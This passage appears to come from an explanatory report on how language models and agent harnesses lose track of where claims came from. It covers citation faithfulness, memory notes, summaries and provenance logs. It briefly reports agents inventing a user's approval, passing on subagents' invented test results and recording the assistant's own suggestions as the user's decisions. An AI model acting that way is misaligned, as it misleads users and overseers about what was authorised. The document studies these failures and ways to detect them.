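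Other developers' figures are even harder to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. That comparison covers misbehaviour in general, so an invented approval could be one of many reasons for a flag. The newsletter thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving the results.

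Agents that direct other agents can lose track of a source in another way. If a subagent invents a test result, the agent directing it receives that result as supplied evidence, with a tag that correctly names the subagent as the source. Before publishing the card for Opus 5, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal records. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft didn't mention that Opus 5 could pass on claims from its subagents without checking them. Anthropic broadly accepted the criticism and plans to study such settings.

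## Whether citations show where an answer came from

Many products give users citations, but few users see the logs that would show how a model reached an answer. A cited passage can support a claim that the model did not get from it. Readers still tend to take a citation as evidence both that the passage supports the claim and that the model got the claim there.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. A search returns one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have read the answer there, or it may have recalled the answer from training and then looked for a passage that mentions Berlin, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is the same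 either way, but in the second case the model has presented an answer it recalled as one it read in the document. A model that only matches words could just as easily cite the nightlife document, which doesn't support the answer.

A citation supports a claim if the cited passage backs it, and is faithful if the model used that passage to make the claim. Wallat and colleagues require both before they call a citation faithful. A passage can also influence a claim without supporting it. Suppose a leaflet about the Calder Street baths says "The council restored them in 1988", and a model misreads this and writes that the baths opened in 1988. The leaflet caused the claim but doesn't back it.

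### How researchers score support

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes two standards from 2023 that shaped this work. AIS ("attributable to identified sources") set out how to judge whether a source supports a statement. ALCE, a set of test questions and scoring rules, automated a similar judgment using a model that decides whether one text implies another.

Current evaluations still follow the same steps. An evaluator splits an answer into sentences or claims, finds the passage cited for each, and judges whether the passage supports it fully, partly or not at all. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence-by-sentence version used at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems.

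Suppose a model writes four sentences about the baths, with at most one citation each, and partial support counts as half.

| Sentence | Cited source | Support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith Rowan designed the baths. | Leaflet | Full | 1 |
| They opened in 1931. | Leaflet | None | 0 |
| The council restored them in 1988 and added a café. | Leaflet | Partial | 0.5 |
| They are the oldest baths in the county. | None | None | 0 |

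Citation precision is the total score divided by the number of citations, and citation recall is the total divided by the number of sentences:

precision = 1.5 / 3 = 0.50

recall = 1.5 / 4 ≈ 0.38

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) points out that a missing citation lowers recall but not precision. If the model left out its citation for 1931, precision would rise to 0.75 and recall would stay the same. If the leaflet gave 1931 on its second page, that sentence would score 1, whether the model had read the year there or remembered it from training.

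The scores also depend on the judge, which is often another model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges on deliberately difficult citations, of which 18.4% deserved to pass. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.75 out of 1. A high F1 score means that a judge passed most of the citations that deserved it and few that didn't.

A system can also score well by filtering its citations with a test similar to the evaluator's. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports that such filtering raised one team's automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99. In a separate evaluation, human graders gave variants of the team's system precision scores of 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, but a near-perfect automatic score doesn't guarantee that people would agree.

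### Results for current systems

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on research questions. They then fetched each cited page and had a model check the claims against it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 77% of cited claims for Claude Opus 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.2, 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% for GPT-5.4. The lowest figure was 24%, for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

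More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read.

Their scoring may understate how accurate the citations are. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a sentence the citation was not meant to support can count as a failure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found much higher accuracy for such citations, at 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. It also found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were made up. Figures from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and none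 of them measures whether a model used the page it cited.

### Removing passages

If a model took a claim from a passage, removing the passage should make the claim less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turn this idea into a score for every sentence in the context. They remove a random half or so of the sentences, compute how likely the model now is to write the same claim, and repeat this with different selections. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i remains and 0 if it is gone, and let p be the probability of the claim. ContextCite then fits the equation

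ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, which is easier to model as a sum. The weight wᵢ is the score for sentence i, and b is a constant. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of removal were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

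The method has trouble when two passages each contain the answer. Suppose a leaflet and a newspaper both give 1931, and the model writes that year with a probability of 95% if it has either of them and 5% if it has neither. Removing one passage at a time changes nothing, so a test that did only this would conclude that neither passage mattered. ContextCite sometimes removes both. If all combinations are equally common, an ordinary linear fit gives each passage a weight of about 2.9, but its predictions are off:

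| Passages left | Actual probability of "1931" | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 99% |
| One | 95% | 81% |
| Neither | 5% | 19% |

The problem gets worse when more passages repeat the same fact. If five passages all give the year, random selection removes all five in only one of every 32 rounds on average, so the usual 32 rounds might never show that the model needed at least one of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside some rounds to check the predictions.

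Parametric memory acts as another copy of a fact, and it remains when a passage is removed from the context. If the year is already in the model's memory, removing the leaflet has little effect on the answer, even if the model took the year from the leaflet. A removal test therefore measures whether the model needed a passage, which can differ from whether the model used it.

ContextCite can also miss a source when the model relies on its own previous sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, which stays in place during the test, so the method may find no source for the age. Similarly, a model that has guessed 1931 could then mention a centenary in 2031 without using the leaflet. A developer could detect this by including the model's earlier statements among the parts to remove.

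### Changing the facts

Researchers can also change what a passage states instead of removing it. Abbas and colleagues found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had followed the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. The researchers discarded answers with neither number and most answers with both.

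Six models, five sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 800 questions. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from the model's memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these recalled claims had a citation. In one case, the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but Qwen2.5 7B gave the true year, 1037, and cited two of the passages.

The rate depends on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the new year was two to five years away from it, and in 16.3% when the new year was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the small changes are the better guide. Qwen2.5 14B often repeated the false date but added that the source seemed wrong, which a reader would probably find more useful than either year alone.

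Small oversights can also distort the result. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title of an article about the Olympics. After they changed the titles too and dropped questions that contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The researchers then tested whether an automatic support check could pick out the recalled claims. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen recalled claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. The check's average AUC was 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

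Abbas and colleagues argue that such a check must fail, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. This is true in ordinary use, when the passage and the model's memory contain the same fact. But their experiment doesn't show this, because they changed the passages. A passage that gives 1866 doesn't support an answer of 1037, and a good check should detect the mismatch. None of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5 7B recalled cited a passage containing the claimed number, so a simple text search would have caught them all. The result mainly shows that these checkers fail to detect wrong numbers.

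The best detectors compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged an AUC of 0.79. Even these detectors mostly picked up what the model knew rather than where its answer came from. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but when given the changed passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

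A model may also take its answer from one document and cite another. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They took a few words from a claim the model had made, added them to a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

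Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and added a comparison without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger to identify the actor who played the Joker. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Relevant but previously uncited passages received 9% to 15% of citations on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on one based on web pages, after subtracting citations that would have occurred anyway.

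The comparison matters most for passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. When any citation of such a passage was counted, the rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words. It was 100% without them, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Added words from the answer to another passage | Model cites that passage | 12% to 57% |
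| Khan and Bhuyan | The same, with a comparison | Extra citations caused by the words | 2.9% to 14.8% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Replaced a number in all passages | Model keeps the original number | 1.2% to 15.7% |

These rates measure different things, because the planted words test where a model puts its citation and the changed numbers test where it got its answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their result may have an innocent explanation, since a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the cartoon summary once it contains the planted words. All the models in the table are small or several generations old, but both tests need only a model's answers, so researchers could run them on current systems.

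Work on a model's internal states suggests why a few words can lead it to cite a document. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B either a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an unrelated one, then swapped activations between the two cases. Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, while swapping those at the answer had less effect. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that matching names can trigger a citation, in a process that runs alongside answering. However, the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so matching names was a reliable way to identify the relevant document in this experiment. It remains unclear how often the model would cite a document that names Uganda but not its capital.

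### Internal states with and without the document

When a document agrees with a model's memory, the model can produce the same text whether it uses the document or its memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the model's activations rather than in its text. They named their method after reality monitoring in people.

They run the model once with the document in its context and once without it. At each of several layers, they compute

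LTS = ⟨hᶜ − h⁰, v⟩

Here hᶜ stands for the activations on the last token with the document, and h⁰ for those without it. The vector v is the direction in which the difference between them varies most across a set of sample passages. The brackets mean that we multiply matching numbers and add the results. If the difference is (3, 4) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A simple classifier then combines the scores from the different layers with some measures of the output.

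For each of nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the researchers used 250 short Wikipedia passages. Half were from before March 2017 and had probably been in the training data. The researchers treated the other half, from after February 2018, as unseen. The classifier separated the two groups with a mean AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the baselines.

The baselines measured only how predictable the document's text was to the model, without comparing runs with and without the document, so the gap between them and the new formula exaggerates what the formula adds. An existing technique that reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers had a mean AUC of 0.86. The better evidence that the signal is internal is that measures based only on the output had a mean AUC of 0.58, and leaving them out of the classifier made almost no difference.

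Yu and colleagues stress that their method detects whether a document was probably in the training data, not which source an answer used. A model can take its answer from the document it is given even if it saw that document in training, and it can recall a fact from elsewhere while reading a new document. The method can therefore indicate that recall is possible, but not that it happened in a particular answer.

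Even the claim about training data is uncertain. Models released years after 2018 may have trained on both the older and the newer passages. Matching the passages by topic preserved most of the signal, but the matched passages still differ in date. On another collection of Wikipedia text, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.55, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this result to differences in where the texts came from.

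### Ways to make models cite

The simplest way to add citations is to let the model answer and then search for a passage that resembles each claim. Wallat and colleagues describe such citations as unfaithful by design, because a passage found afterwards can't have influenced the answer. This method also scored below the others in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), where the most similar passage was often not the best evidence. A model that writes citations as it answers has the passages in its context, but the planting tests show that its citations can still be unfaithful.

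Training can improve citations if it rewards models for citing text that supports their answers. LongCite, a method from 2025, trains models to point to the supporting sentences in a long document. Training for correct answers alone seems to do little. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from Qwen2.5 7B with rewards for correct answers. Two moved their citations to the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on one set of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and the agents couldn't run their own searches.

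SelfCite, also from 2025, uses removal tests as a reward. It favours citing text that makes the answer likely on its own and whose removal makes the answer less likely. This comes closer to rewarding faithfulness but has the same difficulty with facts the model already knows. When Abbas and colleagues used similar measures to detect recalled claims, the mean AUCs were only 0.59 and 0.67. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model whenever its citation moves to planted words.

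Another approach is to have the model select or quote its evidence before it writes the answer. The quotation is then already in the context and can influence the answer. But the model has read the question by then, so it may recall an answer and choose a quotation to match.

Exact quotation makes citations easier to check, because a program can search for the quoted words in the source. *ResearchQA* (2026) scores models this way, after removing differences in formatting. A stricter system can have software copy the quotation directly from the document, so that the model cannot invent one.

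But a real quotation may still not support the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to put an exact quotation after every medical claim. A model then judged whether the quotations alone fully supported each claim. The last column shows the share of supported claims after the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations.

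| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 scored low mostly because its quotations were too short. They at least partly supported nearly all its claims, and the sections it had been given usually contained the rest of the support. But it may have already known those details rather than taken them from the guidelines. The models in this test also wrote each claim before its quotation, so they could easily have found the evidence afterwards.

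### What each method can catch

None of these methods was designed to catch all three errors about a model's own text. Most benchmarks check claims only against documents, so they would miss a false claim about what the user said, such as "You told me the baths opened in 1931". Some methods could catch more of these errors if developers applied them to the whole conversation.

| Method | Misattributed authorship | Undue weight on own text | Recall reported as reading |
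|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | Yes, if it includes the user's messages | No, but it can show that a premise lacks support | Only if the passage doesn't back the claim |
| Exact quotation | Yes, if the model must quote what the user wrote | No, but it can expose a premise with nothing to quote | Only if no quotation backs the claim |
| Removing text | No | Partly, by removing the model's earlier answer | Sometimes, but not reliably if the model knows the fact |
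| Changing facts | No | Partly, by changing the model's earlier answer | Yes, for facts that a tester can plausibly change |
| Comparing internal states | No | No | No, it only suggests that recall is possible |

Removing or changing an earlier answer shows how much the model relies on it, but not whether that reliance is justified.

For the plaque, requiring an exact quotation would probably be enough to expose the guess, because the leaflet contains no opening year to quote. If the leaflet did give 1931, a tester would have to change the year in the leaflet instead. Both checks also assume that the text came from outside the model. If an agent saves its guess in a summary and a later search retrieves that summary as a document, the year is still a guess, even though the model can quote it exactly and cite the document faithfully.

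## Keeping a record of where text came from

A reader can follow a citation back to a text, but the model may have written that text earlier. Tracing the year 1931 to its source requires a record of how it got there. Such records tend to be lost when a model rewrites text: when the harness summarises a long conversation, when an agent saves a note to memory, and when one agent reports to another. The new text gets a single role tag, which can't record a separate source for each fact.

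### One guess, two summaries

Suppose the conversation about the Calder Street baths becomes too long for the context window. The harness has the model summarise it, and later summarise that summary. The wording here is invented.

| Stage | Text in the context | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "They opened in 1931." | The reasoning that called the year a guess |
| First summary | "The user wants a plaque for the baths (architect Edith Rowan, opened 1931)." | The assistant's tag on the year |
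| Second summary | "Plaque details from the user: architect Edith Rowan, opened 1931." | The line between the user's request and the details added to it |
| Later reply | "You gave 1931 as the opening year." | |

The last reply reports the second summary correctly. The mistake about authorship happened earlier, when that summary named the user as the author of everything attached to the request.

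Telling the model to leave out anything uncertain may not help. The prompt in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) does this and limits the model to what the conversation states clearly. But a guess can also be stated clearly, as in "They opened in 1931." Such a rule would remove a guess that the model had marked as uncertain but keep one that it had stated confidently.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) measured how much of a summary has no outside source. They ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in simulated apps, using the summary prompt from OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. A separate model then checked whether each of 26,881 summary entries had support in a tool's output or in the previous summary. It found no support for 17.9% of the entries. The unsupported share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 21.0% for decisions, 67.7% for open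 tasks and 86.1% for the user's pending requests.

The last two figures don't mean that the model invented most of these entries. Min and Chen didn't count the user's original task as a source because it stays in the context, so an entry that correctly repeated the task could count as unsupported. The checker was also biased toward finding no support, so they describe their figures as upper bounds.

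Min and Chen then examined 35 failed runs. In 29, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in the summary, and tool outputs supported only four of those entries. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced only failures, so their count doesn't show how often agents followed unsupported entries without harm.

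Their remedy, deleting unsupported entries after each summary, provides better evidence that these entries matter. It raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%, across two sets of tasks and two models, and required one extra request to the checking model per summary. But the checker keeps a whole entry if any of its information has a source, so an entry with the guessed year could be kept because it also contains the architect's name. The guess would then have a source at the next summary, because the previous summary counts as one.

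### Notes saved to memory

Many agents also save notes to use in later conversations. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about real users. For 96% of the notes, they found no request from the user to save anything. They judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had written. Some of the other 16% may have inferred too much from the user's own words, so that figure is not a rate of source confusion.

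*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the question more directly, in a controlled experiment. It uses pairs of conversations that contain the same statement from different sources. In one kind of pair, the user makes a lasting choice in one conversation, while in the other conversation the assistant suggests that choice and the user never responds. Seven models then wrote memory notes from the conversations, using seven sets of instructions.

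The models saved the assistant's unanswered suggestion in 671 of 2,450 cases. In 318 of those (47%), the note omitted that it was only a suggestion, typically presenting it as the user's decision. This is the most direct measurement of an assistant's words being attributed to the user. However, the researchers had planted the suggestion, so the model writing the note hadn't generated it, and the result doesn't show that models have special trouble with their own words.

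Across all seven kinds of source, the notes included the statement without its necessary label in 17.8% of cases, included both in 8.2% and left the statement out in the other 74%. A low error rate can therefore mean that a system saved very little. GPT-5.5 made no errors under one set of instructions because it saved none of the 350 statements. When the researchers marked the statement and required the models to save it, the error rate was 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who had said what cut this to 9.9%, but the rates for individual models ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

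The kind of error found in faulty memory notes also depends on the material. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) counted the faulty notes that kept a claim but lost its source or its uncertainty, as when "someone said Alice was promoted" becomes "Alice was promoted". These made up 55% of the faulty notes from conversations full of hearsay and 7% of those from business email. Kwon's program compares each note with its source, mostly using word lists, and about one in four of its warnings is a false alarm. On text it had not been tuned on, the program found 94% of negations but only 49% of attributions, because attributions can be worded in too many ways.

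Models summarising a note are more likely to preserve a claim's uncertainty when it is in a labelled field than when it is in a bracketed aside. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims with their uncertainty in one format or the other, then had models compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of cases with the field and 14.4% with the aside, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the aside longer didn't help. Haiku lost the uncertainty in most cases even with the field, so a field is safest where the summarising model can't rewrite it.

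### Reports from one agent to another

Suppose one agent researches the baths and another writes the plaque. The researcher reports, "Architect Edith Rowan, opened 1931." Even if the harness correctly labels this message as the researcher's, the writing agent can't tell which half came from the leaflet. This is the situation behind Anthropic's concern that Opus 5 could pass on its subagents' claims unchecked.

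*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how one invented fact can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to find. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often source labels disappear when text passes between agents. The results on memory notes suggest that the rate could be substantial, because an agent's report, like a memory note, is a model's rewriting of what it has read.

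### Marking each token's source

Chat training already teaches models to use role tags like those in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but these tags appear only at the start and end of a message. A developer can instead mark every token in the message.

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes a method called instructional segment embedding, which adds a second list for the token's source:

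zᵢ = E(xᵢ) + S(sᵢ)

Here E(xᵢ) is the usual embedding of token xᵢ, and S(sᵢ) is a vector the model learns for source sᵢ. The sources can be system, user, data and output, so the model's own text can have its own vector.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding instead. It leaves tokens in instructions unchanged. For tokens in data, such as a document, it splits the embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). For example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The same word therefore enters the model with a different embedding in each role, and the method adds no parameters.

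They fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples. In their test, a model should follow a stray instruction when it appears among the instructions but not when it appears in the data. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models trained with special boundary tokens and an explanation in the prompt. The learned marks gave no consistent improvement. Rotation mostly left the models' general usefulness unchanged, though one of two measures fell for Mistral 7B.

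The main drawback is that a developer has to change how the model reads its input and then retrain it, which someone who rents a commercial model can't do. The test also measures whether models separate instructions from data, which is a different skill from separating their own text from a user's. Zverev and colleagues used only two marks, neither of them specifically for the model's output, and left systems with more than two marks to future work.

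Even a perfect mark of this kind would show who wrote a token, not where its information came from. When the model writes its summary of the baths, "Edith Rowan" and "1931" are both marked as output, although only the name came from the leaflet. In models with a self-index, the internal mark on an assistant message has the same limit.

### Records the model can't rewrite

The harness can write each message to a numbered log, with the time and the channel it came from (the keyboard, a tool or the model), and let the model read the log but not edit it. Recording the channel is safer than copying the role tag, because most "user" entries in Claude Code's saved sessions are tool results.

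Memory systems differ in how much source information they keep. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a rival system, MemGPT keeps the raw log, Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, and Memobase deletes its sources.

The original text is worth keeping as well as the label. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could correct an error from an earlier session. When the saved memory lacked the source that determined the answer, the models had no evidence to recheck, and all of them scored zero, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Opus 4.8. When the memory included the source, Opus scored up to 100%.

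A summary can link to stored originals and still be false. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that its system can recover exactly the sources recorded for an entry, provided every entry cites something in the archive. The proof holds whether or not the entry describes those sources correctly.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea from Johnson and colleagues' work on source monitoring. Its system stores exact passages separately from the claims a model derives from them, and every claim must link to at least one passage. The system averaged 48.3 on a test of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. Those scores measure memory in general. As described, the rule could also let a passage from the assistant's own earlier answer support a claim, so the guess about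 1931 might pass.

Labels also need to follow data through tools. If the model sends its draft to a design program, the finished plaque comes back labeled as tool output, and the date 1931 looks like outside evidence. The harness can prevent this by giving the program's output the same labels as its input.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) applies a similar rule to memory. The model only proposes entries, and the surrounding program stores and labels them. Once the model reads an outside document, anything it writes later in that session gets the document's identifier and counts as untrusted. A merged entry keeps the sources of all its parts and gets the lowest trust level of any part.

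This is a cautious way to decide what to trust, but it can misstate where a fact came from. The model guessed 1931 after reading the leaflet, so the entry would carry the leaflet's identifier. Anyone who took that identifier for a citation would conclude that the leaflet gave the year. A record should therefore list the texts the model had read separately from the text that supports the claim.

Indiscriminate caution also has drawbacks. Zhan and colleagues gave models a saved statement and a task that needed it, such as filling in a user's profile. The models should have acted on the statement only if the user had made or approved it.

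| What the model received | Acted when it shouldn't | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Statement without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Statement that mentions its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Statement without its source, plus a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Statement without its source, always labelled "unendorsed" | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The correct label worked far better than mentioning the source in the sentence. But only the labels came with instructions about what each one allowed, so part of the difference may come from the instructions rather than the format.

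Zhan and colleagues also produced labels automatically. A model identified which message in the numbered conversation established each memory note, and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. In a complete run, from conversation to action, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while authorised tasks succeeded about as often as before (40.0% against 39.7%). The cases came from only 50 base conversations, so the true error rate could still be a few per cent. The method requires one more model call and can't restore statements missing from the notes.

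The same log can show whether a user approved an action. Before publishing an article, for example, the harness would check for a message that came from the keyboard after the agent proposed publishing it. An approval that the model wrote for itself, as in Dwyer's case, would fail this check however the model described it. A real but vague message, such as "clean up the batch", would still need interpretation. A button tied to one specific action avoids that problem but interrupts the user. There seem to be no published figures on how many invented approvals such checks stop in deployed agents.

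### One record from entry to use

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists what a memory entry should carry, including its type of source, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence and history of changes. In the conversation about the baths, the leaflet is message 3 and the model's first answer is message 4. A record of the guess, and the one that later replaces it, could look like this:

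| Field | First record | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The baths opened in 1931 | The baths opened in 1934 |
| Author | Assistant, message 4 | User, message 12 |
| Supporting text | None | "The opening-day programme says 1934" |
| Read beforehand | Leaflet, message 3 | Not applicable |
| Certainty | Unverified | Stated by the user |
| Time | 2 March, 10:14 | 9 March, 15:40 |
| History | New | Replaces the first record |

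The harness fills in the author, message number and time from the log. The model proposes the claim and any supporting quotation, and the harness searches the named message for those exact words. The harness finds no opening year in the leaflet, so the field stays empty.

A week later, the user asks for the final wording. The harness retrieves the first record with all its fields and applies the rule that unsupported dates can't go on the plaque. The model can then write, "I suggested 1931 earlier, but I have no source for it. Do you know the year?" The user's reply, 1934, becomes message 12. The harness creates a replacement record and keeps the original, so anyone can later check the log to see where 1934 came from.

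Each record should hold only one claim. If the harness merged the architect's name and the guessed year into one record and gave it the lower of their two trust levels, the name would be marked as unverified too, even though the leaflet supports it.

### Finding the step where an error entered

Without such records, someone has to work backwards through an ordinary log. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, a benchmark from January 2026, tested whether models can do this. It contains 693 logs from seven kinds of agent, with an average of 7.6 steps, and 443 of the logs end in a plausible but wrong answer. The model has to find the first step whose correction would have fixed the result:

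t* = min { t : y ≠ y* and y⁽ᵗ⁾ = y* }

Here y is the agent's answer, y* is the correct answer, and y⁽ᵗ⁾ is the answer the agent would have reached if step t had been correct. Human annotators decided which step was t, and initially agreed with one another on 77.9% of steps.

Of 13 models given the whole log at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the step in 41.1% of cases. Random guessing would find it in 8.7%. Errors in using tools were the hardest to find, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on logs of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with at least 11. Reading the log one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Liu and colleagues had also removed the logs on which four test models all agreed, so accuracy on ordinary logs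 could be higher.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step that caused it. In *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025) had three copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet analyse logs from groups of agents and vote, with votes weighted by confidence. This method identified the right agent in about 68% of cases and the exact step in 27% to 28%. On the handwritten logs, it used about 54,000 tokens, compared with about 17,000 for a single reading of the whole log.

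A guess that contains a distinctive word or number is much easier to trace. A program can search the log for "1931" and find that it first appears in message 4, with nothing earlier to support it. Kwon's FACTWASH similarly compares successive versions of a memory and identifies the rewrite that dropped an attribution, though Kwon had tried this on only three chains of rewrites before building the feature. Neither approach would find a forgotten step or a bad plan, because these leave no single word to search for.

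### Correct labels and wrong dates

These records are most useful for catching misattributed authorship. If the model writes "You told me the baths opened in 1931", the harness can search the messages the user typed and find no such statement. The check relies on the log, so it works even if the model can't recognise its own text.

A record can also reveal that a model presented something from memory as something it read, but only if the document doesn't contain it. If the leaflet does give 1931, neither the log nor a citation check can show whether the model took the year from the leaflet or from memory.

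Labels help least when a model gives its own text too much weight. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 still became more confident when it was shown an answer identified as its own. A better record of sources also may not improve how a model uses evidence. When *MIRAGE* (2026) added a source to every fact in a summary, one Qwen model's attribution score rose from 79 to 95, but its score for grounding answers in the evidence rose only from 44 to 47. The grounding scores of two other Qwen models fell.

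A correct label could do harm. In Tsui's tests, models corrected a mistake more often when it was in the user's message than in their own turn. If the same is true of memory notes, changing a guess's label from "user" to "assistant" would make the model less likely to check the guess, even though the record would be more accurate.

A rule about evidence avoids this, because it applies to any unsupported date, whoever wrote it. But the rule needs exceptions, because a sum the model has worked out correctly has no outside source either. The harness would have to accept a repeated calculation as support or keep asking users to confirm arithmetic.
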